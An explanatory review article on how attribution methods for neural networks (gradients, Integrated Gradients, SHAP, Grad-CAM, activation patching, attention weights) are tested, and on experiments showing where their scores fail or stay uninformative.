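# Null and failure results in neural network attribution methods

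## What do attribution methods measure, and what counts as a null result?

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a score meant to represent its contribution to that output. Related methods score the network's internal parts instead. Developers use the scores to debug models, and a doctor might see them beside a model's proposed diagnosis, so it matters whether they are right. This is hard to check because, for most networks, nobody has an independent list of the true contributions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers changed something and checked whether the scores changed.

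Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Suppose the person puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, and the model predicts a total of $115,000. The second investment matters more per dollar, returning $10 against $1.05, but the first matters more to the total, contributing $105,000 against $10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, but the parts have to add up to the total.) Ancona and colleagues call the per-dollar kind of score local and the share-of-the-total kind global. Both are correct, but a lot of confusion about attribution comes from reading one as the other.

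### Scores for the input

For a model f and an input x whose i-th feature is xᵢ, the *gradient* is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the change in output per unit change in the feature, for very small changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. The paper approximated the network near a given image by a linear function and used the size of each pixel's derivative as a measure of that pixel's importance. For the investments, the gradients are 1.05 and 10.

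*Gradient times input*, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, multiplies the gradient by the input to give each input's share of the total, here $105,000 and $10,000. *Occlusion* removes an input and measures the change in output, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0). For a picture, it measures the drop in the score when a grey patch covers a region. On the linear model, occlusion gives the same two figures as gradient times input.

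*Integrated Gradients*, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, requires a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For images this is often a black picture. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

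The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With a baseline of zero dollars, the scores are again $105,000 and $10,000.

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the features the players and named the result *SHAP*:

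φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of features that leave out feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's average output given the values of the features in S. SHAP therefore compares the input with the average case. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the weight times (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ). If the average customer put $95,000 into the first investment and $200 into the second, the SHAP scores are $5,250 and $8,000. The model is the same, but the new reference puts the second investment ahead again.

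Attribution methods give different scores for non-linear models even when they share a baseline. One example is f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half, and they concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. Occlusion gives each feature a full 1, because setting either to zero brings the output to zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that attribution scores match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot record how features work together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a score means little unless the reader knows the baseline and the other choices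 behind it.

Two further methods belong to image networks. Many such networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass a positive number on and turn a negative one into zero. When a computer calculates a gradient by working backwards through the network, a ReLU blocks the signal wherever its forward input was negative. *Guided Backpropagation*, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also blocks it wherever the backward signal is itself negative:

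R_in = R_out if z > 0 and R_out > 0, otherwise 0

where z is the unit's forward input and R the backward signal. The pictures are sharper, but they no longer show a true gradient, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that the method cannot identify evidence against the output.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids Aᵏ that each record where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each grid by αₖ, the average derivative of the class score with respect to the grid's cells, and computes the map as ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). In the VGG network, this map has only 14 × 14 cells and is then enlarged to the size of the image.

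### Scores for internal parts

A more direct way to measure the importance of a component inside the network is to change its activation (its numerical output). *Ablation* replaces the activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. *Activation patching* replaces it with the activation from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. For example, researchers run a language model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for the other components.

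Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of such an intervention on a set of components S as

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where M is some measure of the behaviour in question. They then define the faithfulness of an attribution as its agreement with these effects, for example the correlation between the two. An intervention effect still depends on the replacement, much as Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline.

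If patching an activation does not change the output, the result shows only that this activation, at this layer and position, did not carry over the difference between these two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, suggests a broader reading, that the relevant information is elsewhere in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the gap between these readings with prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries. Patching between the prompts will find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need those equally.

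### Null results and failure results

A *null result* is an experiment that tested for an effect and detected none, such as a patch that leaves "Rome" in place. A *failure result* shows that a method gives the wrong answer, judged against something known to be true of the model. Occlusion with a zero baseline would fail in this sense if it somehow gave the second investment a score of zero, because that investment has a weight of 10 in the formula. A large network has no such formula to check against. If a saliency map highlights the background behind a dog, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier relies on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors in the method from errors in the model and artefacts of giving the model unnatural inputs.

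They turned to axioms instead, two of which say when a score may be zero. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. If the function does not depend on a feature at all, its score must be zero. (The plain gradient can break the former rule, because a function may be flat at the input itself.)

Most of the experiments on attribution compare two situations rather than a score with zero, and four outcomes are possible.

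| | The attribution changes | The attribution stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes | Expected, though the new scores may still be wrong | Insensitivity: a fault only if the change concerned what the scores are supposed to explain |
| The output stays the same | A fault if the model treats both cases alike; correct if it arrives at the same output by another route | Expected, though both sets of scores may be wrong |

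The investment model shows why the upper right cell needs its condition. Adding a fixed bonus of $500 to every prediction changes the output, but neither investment contributes more or less than before, so unchanged scores are correct. Halving the first investment to $50,000 lowers the prediction by $52,500. The gradient correctly stays at 1.05, because each additional dollar still adds $1.05, but gradient times input must fall from $105,000 to $52,500. If the weight of the second investment is lowered from 10 to 3, even the gradient must change. An unchanged attribution is therefore a fault only when the model's behaviour has changed in the respect that the attribution describes. Similarly, a map for a classifier's "cat" score need not respond to a change that affects only the "dog" score.

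The lower left cell can be misread too. Someone who puts nothing into the first investment and $11,500 into the second also ends up with $115,000, but the scores should change from $105,000 and $10,000 to zero and $115,000. To show that a method's scores changed without cause, one needs two cases in which the model does the same computation, not merely two with the same output.

### Scores that move when the model's behaviour does not

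Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built such a pair. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If m is the shift, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b₁ gets the new bias b₂ = b₁ − w·m. Its input is then

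w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁

exactly as before, and everything downstream is the same too. The two networks have identical weights apart from that bias, identical outputs on corresponding images, and the same accuracy of 98.3%.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros did not. The investments show why. If we record the first one as the amount above $100,000 and add $105,000 to the formula to compensate, every prediction stays the same, but gradient times input now gives the first investment 1.05 × 0 = 0.

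Integrated Gradients with a black image as its baseline was unaffected by the uniform shift, because the black image shifted with the data. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkered pattern instead of a constant grey level, again with a compensating bias, and the method failed with this baseline too. They also solved for the shift that would make gradient times input display a chosen drawing ŝ, m = ŝ / (∂f/∂x) − x, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. A hand-drawn cat was then visible in the digit's maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it derives its reference from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift does not change.

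The criticism of gradient times input is fair, because its scores depend on where the zero of the input scale happens to lie. With Integrated Gradients, the problem is partly the choice of baseline. An all-zero image is black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so the two maps compare the digit with different things. If the experimenters had shifted the baseline along with the images, the difference x − x′ and all the gradients along the path would have stayed the same, and so would the map. But making this correction requires knowing that the data have been shifted. Kindermans and colleagues accept that suitable normalization of the data would have fixed many of the methods in this case, but they doubt that it would do so for every transformation.

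Their experiment is convincing because the algebra guarantees that the model's behaviour is the same. Much work on the *robustness* of attributions lacks this guarantee. Researchers commonly perturb the input slightly, recompute the attribution and count a large difference against the method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that a change that looks slight to a person may affect the network greatly. When they added uniform noise of at most 0.05 to the pixels, the model misclassified about half of the resulting images, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. If an attribution changes along with the classification, the method may be working correctly.

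They propose to count two inputs as similar only if the inputs lie close together and the model's raw scores for the predicted class differ by no more than a set amount δ. For each image they train a small generative network to produce such neighbours, then measure the average distance between the attributions. One of the older measures ranked Integrated Gradients last among the methods on a well-trained classifier of small photographs (83.9% accuracy) and fourth on a badly trained one (56.9%). The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both. This is weak evidence for the new measure, since any fixed trait of the methods, such as the typical size of their scores, would also produce a constant order. A model can also reach similar outputs through different computations, as in the example of the $115,000 reached by two routes, and they deliberately chose a large δ, so the outputs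 need to match only loosely. Their objection to the older procedure holds even without the new measure, because a robustness test that ignores the output cannot distinguish the upper left cell of the table from the lower left. Robustness alone also doesn't make a method good, since a method that returned the same picture for every input would be perfectly robust. In their tests SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, came second for robustness but last for fidelity, the match between scores and the effect of removing features.

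To test whether attributions respond when they should, experimenters change the input, the weights or the training labels. They can add or alter an input feature that the network is known to use, replace the learned weights with random numbers, or train a second network on shuffled labels so that it has nothing to learn about the real classes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomized both weights and labels and found that some methods' maps depended on neither. For any of these changes, experimenters must separately establish that the model's behaviour changed in the relevant respect. With input changes, this is easiest when they have planted the feature themselves.

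## Do image attributions respond to features the network is known to use?

An ordinary photograph comes with no correct saliency map, because the network may rely on the background as well as the object. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. Attribution methods have to find the features that influence the prediction, even if those features are a poor basis for it.

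To know in advance which features a network uses, experimenters build data in which only one thing predicts the label. The test images in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) show circles, squares and triangles on top of crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The scenes are unrelated to the class, so it is reasonable to count any attribution to them as an error, but this does not show which parts of the shape the network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *AttributionLab* (2023) that a network could recognise a square by its corners alone. They also trained a network on images with clues both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. An attribution map that left the centre blank would have been correct, but it would have lost marks on a benchmark based on the design of the data.

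Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared attributions between models. An object pasted into a scene should matter more to a network trained to name objects than to one trained to name scenes. They found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that did not matter. Later experimenters wanted to go further and guarantee that the network needed the planted feature.

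### Artifacts in photographs of birds

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, obtained this guarantee by making everything else in the picture useless. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random. Then they altered only the images with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or by blurring part of the picture. If each original label survives with probability r and flips otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

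p* = max(r, 1 − r)

which is 50% when r is one half. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95%, and these must have used the alteration.

For each map they calculated the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell on the region R where the alteration could appear:

Attr%(R) = Σ_{i in R} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

The share of attribution inside R, the region where the watermark can appear, should be close to 100% however small R is. This holds even for unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is evidence too. A random map would score the fraction of the image that R covers. The methods tested were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which hides random combinations of image patches and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. None consistently came near 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. This is about three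 times as much attribution per pixel inside the region as outside, well above chance, but almost a third of the attribution fell on pixels that carried no information about the label. The result closest to chance came from a text experiment, in which 8.6% of a network's total attention weight fell on the only words that predicted the label, and those words made up 7.9% of the text.

The demand for 100% is somewhat strict. High accuracy shows that the network's decisions follow the watermark, but other pixels may still shift the class score a little without changing any decision, and attribution methods explain the score. Some of the stray attribution may therefore be correct. The methods' results during training are harder to excuse. As a network's accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, it must rely increasingly on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should rise too.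 SHAP's share rose steadily for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and alterations. No method reliably picked out the fainter alterations, which a person is most likely to overlook without help.

### Gradients that highlight an empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested input gradients on a dataset of simple images called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is on top in a random half of the images. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks.

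Shah and colleagues suspected that the map for one image also shows where the digit appears in other images, which they called *feature leakage*. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks now highlighted the digit, not the pattern.

They also proved a version of the result. Suppose that an input has d blocks, that one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal, and that everything else is weak noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they showed that there is a classifier separating the two classes by the widest possible margin, the kind of solution that training approaches if it converges, for which

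‖gradient on block j‖ = c > 0 for every j ≤ d/2, and 0 for every j > d/2.

The gradient correctly excludes the blocks that never contain a signal, but it does not show which of the remaining blocks contains the signal in a given input.

The gradient is calculated correctly. A digit could have appeared in either half of a BlockMNIST image, so the network has to respond to digit-like strokes in both, and a small change to the half without a digit does change the score. The gradient measures that sensitivity, not how much each half contributed to the current score. The map fails only when people use it, as most do, to find which part of the image decided the class.

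In contrast, the gradients of networks that had gone through *adversarial training* highlighted only the digit. Adversarial training alters the training images slightly, within a fixed limit, in whatever way causes the most errors. A likely reason for the difference is that this penalises any response to small stray changes, although Shah and colleagues left the explanation open. Since the result depended on how the network was trained, even with the same method and images, a failure on one network cannot be blamed on the attribution method alone.

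### Regions that cannot matter and weights set by hand

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) cut a network's connections so that some pixels could not affect a given output. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, ran each through the convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own classifier. The other three photographs cannot influence the output for the top left one, so any attribution to them is wrong. They put a photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner to test whether methods would wrongly attribute the output to it.

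The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were almost perfect. The test is easy for these methods because the backward signal is zero where there is no connection. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both photographs of the class. It computes the weight αₖ by averaging over the whole grid, then multiplies the pattern Aᵏ by that weight wherever the pattern occurs. If the top left photograph makes "floppy ear" important, Grad-CAM highlights every floppy ear in the grid. Layer-CAM, a variant without the averaging, did not have this problem. Because the correct answer is certain here, Grad-CAM's map is clearly a failure result. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure whether a method highlights the right pixels within the top left photograph.

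The ranking was quite different on ordinary grids with all connections in place. The gradient methods spread their positive attribution almost evenly over the four photographs, while Grad-CAM concentrated its attribution on the correct one. But Grad-CAM explains only the last stage of the network, which is an easier task. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied them at that same stage.

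Zhang and colleagues went furthest and set a network's weights themselves. Their network counts the pixels of several foreground colours and reports the most common colour. To recognise the integer N, it uses the units

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

For whole numbers, I_{>i} is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so I_N is 1 only when x equals N. A colour detector adds three such units, for red, green and blue, and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matches. Every pixel in a foreground colour matters equally, and the background does not matter. A method passed if its F₁ score was at least 0.5. This score combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant attribution that the method recovers.

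Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the background colour, a very dark grey with the value 20 in each channel. The method multiplies each score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline. For background pixels this difference is 20 with a black baseline, so they can receive credit, and zero with the background colour. Occlusion also failed with the black baseline and passed with the background colour. On a real photograph, nobody knows the right baseline. LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP, found the relevant pixels but often marked evidence for the answer as evidence against it, or the reverse. Grad-CAM passed as a detector of positive evidence after Zhang and colleagues softened the edges of the correct map to allow for the coarseness of Grad-CAM's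 output.

A trained network is unlikely to match colours so exactly, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully resemble one. They therefore treat a pass as weak evidence that a method works. A failure is still a counterexample to any claim that the method, with those settings, works on every network of this general type.

### Artifacts the user does not know about

In all these experiments, the people judging the maps knew where to look, unlike a hospital that receives a finished model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with networks trained to sort X-rays of hands into five stages of development. For some networks, they stamped a hospital tag on every training image from one stage. For others, they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background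 instead. They called a network "spurious" if adding the artifact to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to the marked stage, and "normal" if that figure stayed below 10% for every artifact.

They then compared maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. The ranges below cover the four methods on the hand X-rays.

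| Comparison | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map against a map of the artifact alone (should be high) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious against normal network, images without the artifact (should be low) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious against normal network, images with the artifact (should be low) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The methods found the tag when it was in the picture but missed the blur, even though the network depended on it. They also raised false alarms: when a normal network received an image with a tag, its map resembled a map of the tag alone, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61, although the tag hardly affected its decisions. Guided Backpropagation was best at detecting the tag and worst for false alarms, as expected if it highlights a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

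Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants not warned about artifacts, the median rating for a spurious model was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, the medians were again 3 and 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only a method that tests the network for a concept named by the user lowered the median to 2, and the user has to think of the concept first.

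A reply came the same year. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity measure. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which pointed to the artifact exactly when they should, and heatmaps of pure noise. In the comparison with a map of the artifact, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. A measure that hardly separates the two is a poor basis for calling a method ineffective. (It can behave better in other settings: Adebayo and colleagues found values near zero for pairs of random images.)

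They proposed testing instead whether a second network could tell spurious models from normal ones by their maps. For each artifact, they trained 100 models of each kind, trained the second network on maps from 70 of each, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With Integrated Gradients, the accuracy was 72% to 83% on flat shapes and 99% to 100% on rendered three-dimensional ones. On the rendered shapes, it was at least 98% even for artifact-free images from unaffected classes, whose maps would not look suspicious to a person.

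These results are compatible with the user study because the maps contained information about the artifact that people could not read. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for ways to extract this information, but their detector does not yet solve the hospital's problem. It learned from dozens of models already labelled as spurious or normal for that artifact, and someone who can produce such models already knows which artifact to look for.

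### Benchmarks that delete pixels

Planted features are simple, and a method might do better or worse on the features that networks find in ordinary photographs. Researchers often evaluate attributions on photographs by deleting the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how much the output changes. But a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything the network has seen, and the output may change for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues could measure how much this distorts the evaluation because they knew the correct ranking of the methods on their hand-built network. A common test of this kind, which inserts pixels in order of their scores, agreed only moderately with the correct ranking (rank correlation 0.42). When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, the correlation fell to 0.02.

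Hooker and colleagues introduced *remove-and-retrain* (ROAR) in 2019 to avoid this problem. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Low accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour because it suggests that the deleted pixels were important.

Shah and colleagues adapted the idea into a test called DiffROAR. They trained one network on only the k per cent of pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the k per cent with the smallest, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. The difference is positive if the ranking is useful and zero if it is random. For small fully connected networks, it was positive on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on pictures of clothing. For ResNets, a standard type of image network, it was negative on two sets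 of photographs whenever k was below 40 per cent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. Adversarially trained networks gave positive results on all four datasets, consistent with the BlockMNIST results.

Retraining also makes the score depend on the shape of the deleted region. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are much alike, so a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps, but it cannot recover a bird's head once the whole head is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) compared two ways of deleting half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, neither of which used the model. The retrained network was 71% accurate when random single pixels were deleted and 28% accurate when one random rectangle was deleted. ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as evidence of a better explanation, so it would rate the random rectangle far above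 the random pixels.

Real attribution maps benefit from blurring in the same way. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion rates, a slight Gaussian blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases. Some of these improvements were small. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and deletion rate.

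Song and colleagues point out that blurring cannot add information about the model. If A is the original map, Ã the blurred one, X the image and Z everything that the map could reveal about the model and the method, then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. They also give a two-pixel example in which a map with no information about the model beats an informative one. The label is always equal to the first pixel. The informative map points to the first or the second pixel, depending on the model, so deleting the pixel it points to destroys the label only half the time. Replace it with a map that always points to the first pixel, whatever the model does, and the label is destroyed every time. ROAR rewards a map for finding what is informative in the data, and the model being explained may have used something else.

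Some gains from blurring may be real despite the inequality, because averaging a noisy measurement can bring it closer to the truth without adding information. Rao and colleagues found that heavy smoothing made Integrated Gradients much better at locating the right photograph in their connected grids. The random rectangles are more damaging evidence, because they contain no information about the model that smoothing could have revealed. The same bias might affect DiffROAR, where it would favor scattered pixels because they preserve more of the picture, and it could have contributed to the negative results for ResNets. It cannot explain the BlockMNIST maps, which involve no retraining.

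### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, in which each unit responds to a small neighbourhood of the image. Grad-CAM relies on each late-layer activation describing its corresponding location in the image. This may not hold in a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and passes information between distant ones.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and found that method rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. When the test was whether the map pointed inside a box around the object, Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best on convolutional networks and most transformers, but they did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which takes less compute.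 A stricter test with exact outlines showed that much of their lead came from the use of boxes, which a broad blob can easily hit. Attention rollout, which follows the attention weights from layer to layer, gave very stable maps that located the object badly.

These were real photographs, so a map that misses the object may still be correct. Nishankar and colleagues show that the methods behave differently on the newer networks, but not which maps are right. The difference is a good reason not to assume that the earlier results apply to the newer networks.

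One planted-feature benchmark that does include a plain vision transformer is FunnyBirds, by Hesse and colleagues, with computer-drawn birds whose beaks, wings and other parts can be removed cleanly. It defines the true importance of part j as the change in output when that part is missing:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reported significant limitations in the nine widely used methods they tested. Because the definition refers to the trained model's own output, it avoids the mistake of assuming that the model uses the features its designers intended. But the definition is also the formula for occlusion, so it favours methods that remove parts of the input. If the beak and the wings are each enough to identify the bird, removing either one changes the output little, so the "true"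 importance of each is close to zero.

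## Do attributions in language models follow changes to the text?

Language models seem a good place to test whether attributions respond to changes in the input, because deleting a word from a sentence is easier than removing a bird's beak from a photograph. But the early debate was about a score that the networks already computed when processing text.

### The attention debate

An *attention* layer gives each word i in a text a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to one, and the layer passes on the weighted sum

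c = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ is the vector, or list of numbers, that represents word i at that stage. It is tempting to read a high weight as a sign that the word mattered.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and often found weak correlations. They then shuffled the attention weights for a given text while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. In the same setup, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and often found them.

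The formula allows this when, for example, a review contains "superb" and "gripping" and their vectors push the output equally towards "positive". Moving weight from one word to the other then does not change the prediction. The experiment therefore shows that different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Because Jain and Wallace had replaced part of the original computation, their result does not show that the original weights were irrelevant to it.

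In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a real network must produce its weights for all texts with one set of parameters. They therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. When they transferred both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately, the original weights were more useful, so they did contain information about the words. But on some datasets, a network that gave every word the same weight was about as accurate as one with learned attention, so the learned weights can explain little there. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the later view that the value of attention as an explanation depends on what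 one means by explanation and how one tests it.

### Scores for features inside GPT-2

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared attributions directly with interventions, using sentences from film reviews and GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. It scored the features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rather than words. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, although researchers dispute how far SAE features improve on random baselines. This SAE had 32,768 features for the activations at layer 7.

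GPT-2 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no output for sentiment, so Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two *probes*, small classifiers that predict from the features at the last token whether a review is positive. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used only the 116 features that had some weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. The probes were 76% and 74% accurate. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a form of gradient times input scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

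SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input reduce to the same formula for the linear probe, so their perfect agreement there was only a check on the code. For the neural probe, the correlations between their rankings of the 116 features were 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input, 0.62 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2. They either set its activation to zero (ablation) or added a fixed amount to it (steering), and measured the change in

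logit("wonderful") − logit("awful")

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. An SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, so they compared each result with a run that passed through the SAE without any edit.

The table gives the rank correlations between scores and steering effects over the 116 features. The "size" column ignores signs, and the "direction" column keeps them. Asterisks mark correlations that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

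| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and the two gradient methods (identical) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

With a correlation of 0.28, one ranking accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. The three methods agreed with each other much better than with GPT-2, as expected, because they all explain the same probe against nearly the same baseline. For the same reason, they could agree and still all be wrong about the model.

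But the experiment was itself flawed, because its attributions described features at the last token, while its main interventions changed a feature at every token. If a feature is active at "dreadful" in the middle of a sentence but inactive at the end, its score reflects the inactivity at the end, but steering it at every token also changes what later layers receive from the middle. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered only the last token, as in the table, the correlation for effect size rose from 0.21 to 0.28 for SHAP on the neural probe and from 0.15 to 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. The correlations for direction stayed near zero.

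A more serious mismatch is that the scores explain a probe's output, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's prediction of the next token. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this because they wanted to know about the language model. But a probe can rely on information that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". If they had measured the effect on the linear probe, zeroing a feature would have lowered the probe's output by the weight times the activation. SHAP gives the weight times the activation's distance from its average, so the two would have agreed closely almost by construction. The weak correlations are good evidence against using these scores as a guide to GPT-2, but they do not show that SHAP explained the probe wrongly.

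Averaging is another likely cause of the results for direction. Each score in the table is an average over 2,000 sentences, and positive and negative SHAP scores tend to cancel. In the investment model, customers who invest more than average get positive scores and those who invest less get negative ones, so the average over all customers is zero whatever the weight. Here the reference average came from 100 other sentences in the same dataset, so the averaged scores are mostly sampling error and their signs are almost arbitrary. The probe's weight does not have this problem and, like steering, measures what happens when a feature increases by a given amount.

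Xie and Al-Moubayed find that averaging destroys information about direction. When they scored 100 sentences individually and considered only active features, the SHAP scores predicted the direction of ablation effects better than the averaged scores did. But the correlations were only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, so averaging cannot fully explain why SHAP predicts direction poorly.

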